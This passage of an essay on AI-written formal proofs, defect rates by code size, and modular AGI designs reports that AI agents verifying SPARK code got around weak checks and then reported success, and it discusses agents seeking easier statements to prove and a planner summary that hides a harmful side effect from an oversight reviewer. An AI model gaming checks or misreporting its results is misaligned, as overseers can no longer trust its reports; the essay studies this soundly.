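The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs. OpenNET repeats that figure and adds that the proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. If each of the 239 test programs had a proof of that length, the total would be 143 million lines. A total of 180 million means an average of 753,000 lines per program. The two figures are consistent if 600,000 is a typical length and a few programs needed much longer proofs, or if the total includes extra work such as the zlib proof. A third figure in circulation, a billion lines, is harder to explain because it would mean over four million lines per program.

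Claude wrote 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4 has 19 lines of proof per line of code, and since one line of C usually becomes several instructions, the gap is wider for the same amount of software. Claude's proof is longer even though "does not crash" is a far weaker property than functional correctness. Some of the extra length must come from working with machine instructions, where a proof has to track registers and memory addresses that C hides. Some may also come from Claude having little reason to be brief.

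seL4's proof grew by about 15,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, people would have needed 12,000 person-years to write 180 million lines. Nobody would have written such long-winded proofs by hand, so this overstates the labour saved, perhaps by a lot. It does show that a line of proof has stopped being a useful measure of human effort, which it was within the seL4 group.

### Signal, down to the machine code

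In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied a system called AlphaProof Code to a much more demanding set of properties in libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One agent drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searches for proofs on its own, and Lean's kernel checks each result against the specification that people have approved.

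The proofs cover two parts of Signal, the handshake and the Triple Ratchet. In the handshake, two phones agree on a first secret key using a method designed to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that after a theft the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys. The other proved properties are authentication and the secrecy of the handshake.

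They used two styles of proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so only someone with the right key can read a message. Computational proofs let the attacker run any efficient algorithm and bound the attacker's chance of success, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. Cryptographers had analysed protocols in both ways before, but mostly as paper designs or simplified models. An implementation of a sound design can still leak information through a programming error. These are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

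The finished development has about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives only a lower bound, "over three million". The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which consist of the specifications and a model of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. At the seL4 group's rate, 6.5 million lines would have taken more than 400 person-years.

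Schock also describes a test of the specifications in which DeepMind put two long-fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. Neither proof would have been possible if the specifications had been so loose that any program would satisfy them.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a small program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The proof does not cover group chats or the rest of the library, so it does not verify Signal as a whole.

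### Bugs that the proofs did not cover

Verified software can still fail in places that its proof doesn't cover. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib written and verified in Lean, which revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support software that every Lean program needs to run. The theorem about zlib remained correct, but it covered only the program as Lean defines it, not the runtime that users run with it.

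A proof about the complete binary would also have had to cover the runtime's instructions, so it could not have succeeded while the overflow was reachable. This is a strong practical argument for verifying machine code, even at 33 lines per instruction.

Other bugs go undetected because the specification requires too little. SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada, has an automatic prover called GNATprove. AI agents have used them to write and verify security software, including cryptography and a chat client, with roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the human supervision that comparable verification by hand needs. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations. For selected cryptographic routines, these proofs established functional correctness, but for the rest of the code they showed only that it would run without errors such as reading past the end of an array. A cipher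 with two constants swapped could pass that check and still encrypt every message wrongly.

GNATprove missed some defects, which people caught by comparing outputs with published correct answers, connecting the software to other programs, or rereading the specifications. Where checks were weak, the agents tried to get around them and then reported success. Aria's ban on Admitted guards against the same behaviour. The kernel makes it acceptable to use a proof from an untrusted author, but only for the statement the kernel checks, and an agent under pressure to succeed will look for an easier statement to prove.

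### What "formally verified" now means

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software". He says the correct form is that someone has verified certain properties of a certain system. In that form, the Anthropic result would read "Claude verified that 239 RISC-V programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, given a model of the processor and of Linux."

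His title refers to an asymmetry between proofs and bugs. When a tester reports a bug, anyone can run the offending input and watch the program fail. A proof makes a claim about every input, so one mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can empty it of meaning, and a reader has no equally quick way to notice. (The billion-line figure for Anthropic's project comes from this essay, which suggests how loosely even specialists handle such claims.)

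Keles argues that when people wrote the proofs, the labour offered some protection against worthless theorems, because nobody would spend years proving a triviality about a kernel and stake a reputation on it. Other researchers also reviewed the seL4 kernel and the verified compiler CompCert at length and built further systems on them, and even these had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number of reviewers has not kept pace, and an agent can prove a worthless theorem as easily as a valuable one.

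Keles is nonetheless optimistic about verifying some layers of software. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a job engineers can define, and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists. Proofs become harder to state as software gets closer to the user, and a requirement such as "never manipulate the user" is among the hardest to state.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar view from commercial practice at Runtime Verification, a software verification company. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise one of Anthropic's own programs and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real. But when a model chooses both the specification and the simplified version of the program to reason about, a successful proof does not establish that the program is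 correct. In their view, the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model the program.

### Whether size still limits proof

For properties like crash freedom, a program's small size is no longer much of an advantage. The specification is one sentence however long the code is, a model writes the proof, and people can repeat the process for hundreds of libraries. Proving that new code behaves exactly like old code also requires no long new specification, because the old program serves as the specification. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, proved a faster version of a C library for big-number arithmetic equivalent to the original.

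These results are weaker evidence about large programs than the totals suggest. A binary of 18,000 instructions corresponds to perhaps a few thousand lines of C, which is fewer than seL4 has. The 180 million lines are spread across many separate proofs, and we can't infer from a hundred small proofs how much work it would take to verify one program a hundred times as long. Even proving that a program won't crash requires invariants about its data, so the work could still grow with the square of the program's length if the program doesn't divide into modules.

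The Signal proof is a useful rough check on how proof length grows with specification size, because it is a single connected development with a substantial specification. Its 26,000 trusted lines are 5.3 times seL4's 4,900 lines of specification. Scaling up from seL4, Signal would have needed about 875,000 lines of proof if length grew in proportion to the specification, and 4.6 million if it grew with the square. The actual 6.5 million is closer to the square, but the comparison is shaky because the trusted lines include a model of the processor and AI-written proofs about machine code are long for other reasons. These figures don't suggest that AI has slowed the growth, but it has made each line so much easier to produce that needing a few million of them no longer stops a project.

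Somebody still has to read the specification and the model of the machine, because no checker can do this for them. At a careful 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours to read Signal's 26,000 lines, or about six and a half working weeks. A specification ten times as long would take well over a year, even if the agents finished their part overnight. Reading time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the specification, or somewhat faster if readers must also consider how its parts interact.

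When AI systems write the proofs, a compact AGI design loses part of its expected advantage. A short program reduces proof effort, but the limiting factor is now the time people need to read the specification, which depends on the length of the specification rather than the program. The successes so far also relied on specifications that were easy to obtain from a fuzz test, an older program or a published standard, or that drew on decades of work by cryptographers. No comparable document exists for AGI safety, and faster proving does not produce one.

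## How defects grow with code size

A shorter program also gives its programmers fewer chances to make mistakes, so a compact AGI design might be safer even if nobody proved anything about it. How much safer depends on the measure of defects. The total number matters to the people who have to fix them. Defect density, the number per thousand lines, is the usual way to compare programs of different lengths. But if a single mistake could be catastrophic, the chance that a program has no defects at all matters most.

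### The chance of having no defects

Suppose that after testing, programs still have an average of 0.5 defects per thousand lines, and that each defect occurs independently of the others. A program of n thousand lines then has 0.5n defects on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of having none as

P = e^(−0.5n).

| Lines of code | Expected defects | Chance of none |
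|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Making a program ten times as long at the same defect density multiplies its expected defects by ten, and its chance of having none falls to the tenth power of what it was. For a 10,000-line program to have a 90% chance of having no defects, the density would have to fall to about one defect per 95,000 lines.

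The independence assumption makes this calculation too pessimistic, because real defects cluster. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* reports that a small number of modules contained most of the faults in three successive telecommunications projects. Defect counts also vary between programs. If half of all 10,000-line programs had no defects and the other half had ten each, the average would still be five, but the chance of a program having none would be 50%. The formula also counts a misspelled error message the same as a fatal flaw, and it assumes that defect density stays the same as programs grow.

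### Whole programs

Coverity, which sells bug-finding software, has data on that last assumption. Its tool does static analysis, examining source code for likely mistakes without running it. Coverity's *Open Source Report* (2008) covers more than 250 open-source projects with 55 million lines in total, ranging from 6,493 lines to about five million each.

The number of reported defects rose with the number of lines. A straight-line fit accounted for 71.9% of the variation in defects between projects, and a fit on logarithmic scales accounted for 79.9%. Coverity suggested that developers could use the size of a project to estimate its defects with "almost 72% accuracy", but this misreads the statistic. When Coverity first analysed the projects, their densities ranged from 0.02 to 1.22 defects per 1,000 lines, so a project of 100,000 lines could have had anywhere from 2 to 122 reported defects.

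Defect density did not rise with project size in the 2008 data. The latest analyses found about 0.20 reported defects per thousand lines overall, but the projects' individual densities averaged 0.28. The overall figure gives large projects more weight, so they must generally have had lower densities.

Later editions differ on whether defect density keeps rising above a million lines. In 2013, Coverity reported a density of 0.35 for open-source projects under 100,000 lines, 0.5 up to half a million, 0.7 up to a million and 0.65 above that. On those figures, a program of 750,000 lines would have about 20 times as many defects as one of 75,000. The previous edition, however, gave 0.44 for projects of half a million to a million lines and 0.75 for larger ones. A program's total defects seem to grow roughly in proportion to its length, perhaps somewhat faster, but nothing here suggests that they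 grow with the square of its length, as proof effort may.

Coverity tested two other ideas about what makes code error-prone. The average length of a project's functions (the named blocks that make up a program) had no relationship with its defect density. The number of lines in a program accounted for 92% of the variation in its cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure that counts decision points, so a program that is simpler by this measure is usually just shorter.

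### Small modules and large ones

Within a single program, small modules often have more known defects per line than large ones. Basili and Perricone were surprised to find this in a satellite project written in Fortran (*Software Errors and Complexity*, 1982). The table combines their error rates, as given in *Optimal function length* (2023), with module counts from Malaiya's *Module Size & Defect Density* (2000).

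| Lines in module | Number of modules | Errors per 1,000 lines, all modules | Errors per 1,000 lines, modules with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 258 | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| 51–100 | 70 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| 101–150 | 26 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Over 200 | 3 | 6.4 | 9.7 |

The last column exaggerates the effect because it leaves out modules with no errors. A module of 50 lines or fewer that has any error must have at least 20 per thousand lines. Suppose every line in a program is equally risky, with an average of 10 errors per thousand. About 61% of 50-line modules would then have no errors. The rest would average about 25 per thousand lines, while 500-line modules with errors would average barely more than 10. With the error-free modules left out, the small ones would look two and a half times as bad as the large ones.

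The column for all modules doesn't have this problem, and it still shows density falling by a factor of 2.5. But the large modules were at least four times as long as the small ones, so each large module had more errors on average. Only 16 modules had more than 150 lines, which makes the lower rows unreliable.

Much better evidence comes from KOffice, an open-source set of office programs. In *Theory of relative defect proneness* (2008), Koru, El Emam and colleagues studied ten KOffice products over nearly eight years. Their modules were classes, the units into which C++ programmers divide their code. The data cover about 5,200 classes and 10,400 defect fixes.

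Classes in such a project keep changing in length, and developers delete some of them, so a single snapshot would be misleading. Koru and colleagues used Cox regression instead, a method that medical researchers use to study how a patient's characteristics affect the risk of death over time. Here the event was a defect fix, and the characteristic was the current length of the class. They found that the rate of fixes followed a power law:

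D = α s^β,

where s is the number of lines, α is a constant and β describes how quickly defects grow with size. If β were 1, defects would grow in proportion to length. The estimates ranged from 0.41 to 0.84, and for nine of the ten products they were below 1 at the 95% confidence level. A class ten times as long therefore had between 2.6 and 7 times the rate of defect fixes.

Koru and colleagues apply this to code inspection. A team with time to inspect 10,000 lines could read 80 classes of 100 lines and 2 of 1,000, or 20 classes of 100 lines and 8 of 1,000. In the painting program Krita, which had the lowest β, the model predicts that the first choice would catch 2.09 times as many defects as the second.

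Dividing a large class into small ones wouldn't necessarily create defects, even though the power law, taken literally, implies that ten classes of 100 lines have between 1.4 and 3.9 times as many defects as one class of 1,000. Koru and colleagues observed classes as programmers had written them, and programmers may have put different kinds of work into small classes and large ones. The defect counts also depend on developers' notes, because the researchers counted any change whose description included "bug", "fix" or "defect".

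Researchers have suggested several reasons for the high defect density of small modules. Programmers may take more care over large modules. Mistakes in how modules connect may be spread evenly among them, which adds more defects per line to a short module than to a long one. Tests may also miss more of the code in a large module, leaving more defects hidden and making its density look lower than it is.

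*Impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020), an earlier post on the same blog as *Optimal function length*, adds that mistakes in code nobody runs never get reported. About 17% of statements in C are "if" statements, which decide whether other code runs. A function with one executable statement has an 83% chance of containing no "if", but a function with ten has a 16% chance. Short functions are therefore more likely to run in full and reveal their mistakes.

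### The dispute over an ideal size

Some researchers claimed that modules have an ideal size. Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the fault density component size connection*, found medium-sized components proportionately more reliable than small or large ones. He put the best size at 200 to 400 lines in any programming language. He suggested that people can hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory, so programmers can understand a module as a whole if it fits within that limit. A larger module forces them to rely on long-term memory, which is more error-prone.

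Fenton and Neil, who reviewed defect-prediction models in 1999, called this the Goldilocks Conjecture. If it were true, AGI developers would have to keep the source code short and also avoid dividing it into pieces that were too small.

The proposed ideal sizes vary widely, which is one reason to doubt them. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists estimates ranging from 25–80 lines to 877 lines. The quality of the analysis is another reason. The estimate of 225 lines comes from Withrow's study of a military communications system with 362 packages (Ada modules). She left out the 62% of packages that had no errors, which inflates the defect density of small packages in the way described above. *Optimal function length* found that the other studies usually cited for an ideal size show density falling as modules grow, with no rise among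 the largest modules.

The main objection is that density is defects divided by size, so a plot of density against size has size on both axes. If every module had two known defects, a 50-line module would have a density of 40 defects per thousand lines and a 500-line module a density of 4. The curve would fall steeply even though size had no effect on the number of defects. Fenton and Neil warned that such plots mislead, and El Emam and colleagues used smoking to illustrate the problem. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of packs smoked per day, but dividing the death rate by the number of packs gives a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point, at about three quarters of a pack, could be misread as the healthiest amount to smoke.

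This objection refutes the advice to avoid small modules, but it doesn't show that their high defect density is an illusion. If β is below 1, small modules have more defects per line, just as light smokers in those figures have more deaths per pack. A team can use density to decide where an hour of inspection will find the most bugs, but not to identify the module most likely to have one.

Malaiya defends an ideal size with a model in which density has two sources. Each module has a certain number of defects, a, simply because it is a module, and spreading these over s lines adds a/s to the density. The instructions themselves contribute b + cs, where c represents the extra difficulty of long modules. The total is

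D(s) = a/s + b + cs,

which is lowest at s = √(a/c). If c is zero, there is no ideal size and density keeps falling as modules grow. The dispute therefore depends on whether long modules become disproportionately error-prone, and this is the part of the curve with the weakest evidence.

El Emam and colleagues tested a related prediction from Hatton's theory, that the risk of a fault stays level up to a certain size and then climbs. They studied two C++ telecommunications systems (83 and 174 classes) and a Java word processor (69 classes), counting only faults that had caused failures for users. In all three systems, larger classes were more likely to have a fault. A model with a threshold never fitted significantly better than one in which the risk rose smoothly from the start. With so few classes, they could have missed a modest threshold effect, but one large enough to guide the design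 of an AGI should have been easier to find.

### What a count of known bugs measures

Fenton and Neil also suggested that large modules can appear reliable because they were tested too little. A hard problem leads to a large design, and if the team then does little testing, it finds few faults in all that code. El Emam and colleagues objected that little testing could explain a low count of faults found before release, but a low count after release would require thorough testing instead. They added that several of the studies had mixed the two kinds of count. Even so, the amount of testing clearly affects how many faults are found.

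Fenton and Ohlsson studied telephone-switching software at Ericsson, comparing the faults that testers found in each module before release with those that appeared in operation. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, in both releases almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then had almost none in use. A manager who ranked modules by known bugs would have worried about the wrong ones. Fenton and Ohlsson also found no obvious relationship between a module's size and its fault density. *New Directions*, which discusses the same results, concludes that size and complexity alone cannot accurately predict defects.

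seL4 is a good example of the effect of searching harder. The 16 bugs known before verification come to about 2 per thousand lines of C, and the 144 that verification added brought the total to about 20 per thousand. Anyone who had calculated the density from the tests alone would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

The 0.20 that Coverity reported in 2008 likewise depends on an old version of its tool, which had 12 kinds of check. With most checks switched on, Coverity typically found about one defect per thousand lines. Four projects with more than 50,000 lines each, including the editor vim and the download tool curl, had eliminated every defect the old version could find. That was an achievement, but they may still have had defects it couldn't find.

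For July 2025, Coverity's *FreeBSD* page lists 12,366 outstanding defects in the operating system's 12.1 million lines, or 1.02 per thousand lines. Developers had fixed another 39,314. In the latest week, the tool detected 355 new defects and developers eliminated 569. Because the tool has changed since 2008, the higher density doesn't show that FreeBSD is worse than the 2008 projects.

AI systems have since made the search for defects more thorough. Claude's work on proving that code cannot crash found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, so the older defect densities are probably too low. People wrote nearly all the code in these studies, and a language model may make different mistakes at a different rate. A theory based on the limits of human short-term memory is also no reason to expect the same ideal module size for a model's code.

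### Size, care and misalignment

Size is most useful for comparing programs that similar teams write and test with similar care. Among such programs, one with ten times as many lines will probably have about ten times as many defects. But differences in care can outweigh differences in size. If the lowest and highest defect densities in Coverity's first analyses were the true densities, a 10,000-line program at the lowest density would have an 82% chance of being free of defects, while a 1,000-line program at the highest density would have a 30% chance.

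The figures also cover only the lines counted. At 0.5 defects per thousand lines, nanoGPT's 600 lines would have a 74% chance of having no defects, but this leaves out PyTorch, where a bug could affect the trained model just as badly.

One wrong sign in microgpt could make each training step raise the loss instead of lowering it, and the network would learn to give real names low probabilities. Shorter code reduces the risk of such bugs. But a system can also be misaligned when its code does exactly what the programmers intended. If somebody added insults to microgpt's list of names, a bug-free copy of the program would learn to produce insults. A reviewer could read all 200 lines without finding anything to fix, because the fault would be in the data and, after training, in the weights. Cutting a training program from 10,000 lines to 1,000 might raise the chance that it has no coding defects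 from 0.7% to 61%, but if both versions ran the same training on the same data, the model would learn the same insults.

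## Modules and the interfaces between them

If proof effort grows with the square of a specification's size, one long specification takes far more work than several short ones of the same total length. An AGI design with many parts could then be easier to verify than a compact one, even if it had more code. How much easier depends on how much work the interfaces add.

### What splitting saves

Heiser makes the case for splitting in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. Suppose that verifying a system with a specification of size S costs S². If people divide it into k equal modules, each has a specification of size S/k and costs (S/k)², or S²/k². All k modules together cost

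k × S²/k² = S²/k.

Ten modules would therefore take a tenth as much effort to verify as the undivided system. Heiser calls this argument vastly over-simplified and lists three problems. Real modules differ in size. The specifications of two modules will almost certainly be longer in total than the specification of the system they form. Someone must also prove that the combined modules do what the whole system should.

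For example, if S is 100, the undivided system takes 10,000 units of work and ten equal modules take 1,000. If one of the ten modules has half of the specification, that module takes 2,500 and the total rises to about 2,780. If splitting makes every module's specification 50% longer, the total is 2,250. The split still saves most of the work in both cases.

Combining the modules could take much more effort, because the number of interfaces can grow faster than the number of modules. In a chain, where each module exchanges information only with its neighbours, k modules have k − 1 interfaces. If every module exchanges information with every other, there are k(k − 1)/2. The table assumes that each interface takes 50 units of effort.

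| Modules | Cost in a chain | Cost if every pair has an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1,917 | 2,417 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 3,250 |
| 14 | 1,364 | 5,264 |
| 20 | 1,450 | 10,000 |

Verifying twenty fully connected modules takes 500 units of effort, but verifying their 190 interfaces takes another 9,500, so splitting the system this way saves no effort. A fully connected design takes the least effort to verify with six modules. A chain takes the least with 14 modules, and only slightly more with ten or twenty.

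Splitting a system into modules matters more when the system is larger. Verifying a specification of size 1,000 as one block would take 100 times as much effort as verifying one of size 100. With the best number of modules for each size, it would take about 10 times as much for a chain and about 23 times as much for a fully connected design. This assumes that each interface still takes 50 units of effort in the larger system, which is optimistic because larger systems tend to pass more complicated information between modules. The figure of 50 is itself invented. If each interface took 500 units, splitting the size-100 specification into ten fully connected modules would bring the total to 23,500, more than twice the effort of verifying it undivided.

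### Why seL4 stays in one piece

In seL4, verifying an interface between two halves of the kernel could take nearly as much effort as verifying the kernel itself. Suppose somebody separated the scheduler from the code that passes messages between programs. Sending a message can make one thread wait and wake another, so the message code has to change information that the scheduler relies on. Each module would need a guarantee that the other left every queue and every thread's status consistent. Those guarantees are the kernel-wide invariants that took most of the effort in the first refinement proof, so the split would still require that work and would add an interface.

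Heiser jokes that a microkernel is "the black gunk that's left" after someone has pulled out all the easy parts. In seL4, he says, almost everything is connected to everything else. Other kernels are described as similar but simpler or more modular, but he says every one he has seen gives up some generality, some performance or both.

Shrinking seL4 made it hard to divide, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AGI design to be both compact and modular. A compact AGI might be hard to divide too. If its planner, world model and learning procedure all read and changed the same information, the source code could be short, but the proof could still need invariants covering all of that information. Nobody can say how likely this is without a design to examine, but a low line count would not be evidence against it.

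### Proving each part on assumptions about the others

Separate proofs are useful only if they can be combined into a proof about the whole system. A module usually works correctly only if the modules around it do, so a proof about one module has to make assumptions about the others. In assume-guarantee reasoning, people prove that each module guarantees something under certain assumptions, and then prove that the rest of the system satisfies those assumptions.

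*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a communication channel with two parts, Input and Output. Input accepts an item, sends it to Output, and waits for an acknowledgement before it accepts another. Output emits the item and then acknowledges it. The channel must alternate between accepting and emitting items, starting by accepting one.

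Input can't guarantee the alternation alone, because a faulty Output might emit the same item twice. But Input's rules ensure it if Output emits exactly one item between receiving an item and acknowledging it, and none at any other time. A second proof, about Output alone, shows that Output meets this condition.

In symbols, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains the module M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The rule is that

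⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption and ∥ for two modules running together. In the example, M₁ is Input, M₂ is Output and P is the alternation.

The guarantees of two modules can also depend on each other, although this looks circular. Suppose each module is guaranteed not to send a corrupted message as long as it has never received one. Neither can be the first to send one, so neither ever does. This argument works for requirements that something bad never happens, but not for requirements that something good eventually happens. If each module is guaranteed to reply once the other has replied, both guarantees hold even if neither module ever replies.

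### Does it save work?

The savings should be largest in model checking, where a program verifies a system by exploring every state the system can reach. Two modules with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states, and three can have a billion. The work can grow exponentially with the size of the system, much faster than the square of that size.

The right assumption is hard to find, because the other module can't satisfy one that is too strong, and the proof about the first module fails if it is too weak. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) report in *You assume, we guarantee* that the method gave them no instant solution to large verification problems. Success depended critically on constructing suitable "abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for other parts of the system.

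Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search. A learning algorithm called L* proposes an assumption, and a model checker tries both proofs. If either fails, the checker produces a counterexample, which either reveals a real bug or helps L* correct the assumption. One of their test cases was a model of flight software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for resources that an arbiter controls. The requirement was that the rover never communicates and drives at the same time. The table gives the time in seconds to verify this requirement.

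| Users | Whole system at once | Part by part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 35.2 |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 91.8 |

Checking the system part by part was slower until the system became too large to check any other way. The method was also slower, or failed to finish, in every test on the other two systems in that comparison, a self-service petrol station and a graphical interface. The team had deliberately chosen properties for those two that had given the method trouble before.

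The method finished far more cases when the interface was narrower. In its basic form, assumptions could include any action the modules shared, and it finished only one of 16 cases within the limits on time and memory. The improved version, which produced the times in the table, started with a few shared actions and added others only when they were necessary for a proof. It finished 13 cases.

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, ran a broader test. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, using two different verifiers. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. In results they called discouraging, assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger.

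This is good evidence that cutting a system in two does not automatically make it easier to verify, since the researchers tried every possible cut. It is weaker evidence about systems designed from the start to have narrow interfaces. The result also comes from verifiers that explore states, whereas the quadratic pattern comes from proofs that people wrote step by step. People writing such proofs can choose a clever assumption that a learning algorithm might never find.

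AI-written proofs give another reason to split a system into modules. The only specifications people still have to read are P, the requirement on the whole system, and the models of whatever the system runs on. They don't need to read an assumption between two verified modules, because if an AI system chooses a bad one, one of the two proofs fails and the checker rejects it. A design with 190 internal interfaces could therefore require a lot of machine work without giving people more to read.

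That advantage disappears if some module has no proof. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues point out in *Explicit Assumptions* that people almost never formally verify all of a program's code, so a proof about one part may depend on unverified assumptions about the rest. Somebody then has to read those assumptions and justify them another way. In a modular AGI, the modules most likely to lack proofs are those whose behaviour is determined by learned weights.

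### How many faults occur at interfaces

Records of ordinary software give some idea of how often modules fail to fit together. In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) surveyed programmers at AT&T about faults that testers had found in a new release of a system with at least a million lines of code. They counted a fault as an interface fault if it involved something a module used from outside itself. Interface faults made up 49% of the design and coding faults. They took longer to fix than the others, so their share rose to 56% when the researchers weighted each fault by the effort of fixing it.

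In older studies, Perry and Evangelist found a higher share, 68%, in another large real-time system. Basili and Perricone found a lower share, 39%, in their satellite project, but interface faults were still the largest class there.

These percentages depend heavily on which faults researchers count as interface faults. Perry and Stieg sorted faults into 22 categories, labelled six of them implementation faults, and treated the remaining 16 as interface faults. The 16 include mistakes in error handling and in the use of a program's own data, which could easily occur inside one module. If we count only the categories for interface complexity, unexpected dependencies and unknown interactions, the share drops to about 20%. The programmers also answered from memory, up to nine months after the repair, and management did not allow the researchers to check their answers.

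Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of software errors on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft explains how interface faults arise. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), she examined 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. About half involved functions that existed but did the wrong thing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other people, such as systems engineers, and rarely from misunderstandings within a team. Often nobody had properly identified or understood the interface. Lutz advised projects not to let the division of responsibility limit communication.

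A 1991 Japanese study by Nakajo and Kume fits this account. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), it traced errors in four products to their causes. Two of the major patterns came from misunderstanding hardware or software interfaces, and two more from misunderstanding what the system or a module was for.

The AT&T programmers named formal specifications of interfaces as the best prevention for only 7% of faults, and walk-throughs of the application, in which colleagues go over a design together, for 25%. They did favour the formal methods for faults that took longer to fix. Perry and Stieg suspected that the answers partly reflected a general American bias against formal methods.

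None of these figures shows that dividing a program creates faults. An undivided program has no interface faults because it has no interfaces, but the same misunderstandings could cause faults between distant lines of its code. A better test is whether modules with more connections have more defects. Alan MacCormack and Daniel Sturtevant compared two systems of similar size, each with more than 20,000 components. In both, the tightly connected components at the centre needed significantly more defect-related work than the loosely connected ones at the edge.

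Size could explain some of this kind of link, because a long module tends to have both more connections and more defects. In another study, El Emam and colleagues tested several measures of design, including coupling (how much a class depends on other classes), on a large C++ telecommunications framework. The measures predicted which classes would have faults, as earlier studies had found, but none of them did once the researchers controlled for class size.

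This result doesn't show that connections are harmless. If a class is long because it has to deal with many other classes, controlling for its length hides part of the harm that the connections do. Evidence from one framework is also too little to generalize from. But the result does mean that AGI developers can't use a simple correlation between coupling and defects to decide how many interfaces are too many. A stronger argument against having many interfaces is the work of proving that they fit together.

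### Proposals for an AGI made of parts

Several people think that dividing an AGI into parts would make it safer, mostly by making it easier for humans to oversee, with or without formal proof. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed comprehensive AI services. He argued that a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit, could do everything people want from an AGI. Some services would develop new ones, and no single agent would need long-term goals of its own.

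Drexler's later open agency model applies the idea to large decisions. Some AI models propose plans, different models criticise them, and people choose between them. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in limited steps with fixed budgets, while others monitor the results. The roles resemble those in a company. The models may be opaque, but people can read the plans and criticisms that pass between them, just as a director can approve a budget without understanding how the accountant's brain works.

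Conjecture, a London AI company, has a related programme called cognitive emulation. The programme would use ordinary code wherever possible, keep each neural component's task small, and have the system reason in steps that people can follow. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, describes the aim as useful AI that stays below the level of AGI, so the programme is partly an alternative to building AGI. Leahy agrees with defenders of simple designs that complexity is the core of the problem. He has said that a beautifully simple and fully understood design for superintelligence would solve the technical side of the risk.

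One of Conjecture's inspirations was Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. New skills can use old ones, so the system stores what it learns as code that people can read. This is close to what Mayer hoped for, which was learned knowledge in a form that people can constrain. But Conjecture noticed that the collection deteriorated over time. Early skills had sensible names like "craftChest", while later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Each file was readable, but the library was filling up with overlapping special cases, and nobody had designed the connections between them.

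Roman Leventov, an alignment researcher, objected to both Drexler's model and Conjecture's. He argued that aligning and interpreting every component would not show that the whole system was aligned or interpretable. He does not oppose designs with many parts, and he expects the first AGI to have about five kinds of neural-network block, a few dozen classical algorithms and a dozen or two specialised tools. A system with 60 parts could have up to 1,770 interfaces between pairs.

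A system can do harm even when all its modules meet their specifications. For example, an open agency might have a planner that must write an accurate one-page summary of each plan, a reviewer that rejects any plan whose summary describes serious harm, and an executor that carries out approved plans exactly. If the planner writes an accurate summary but leaves out a harmful side effect because the page is full, the reviewer approves the plan and the executor carries it out.

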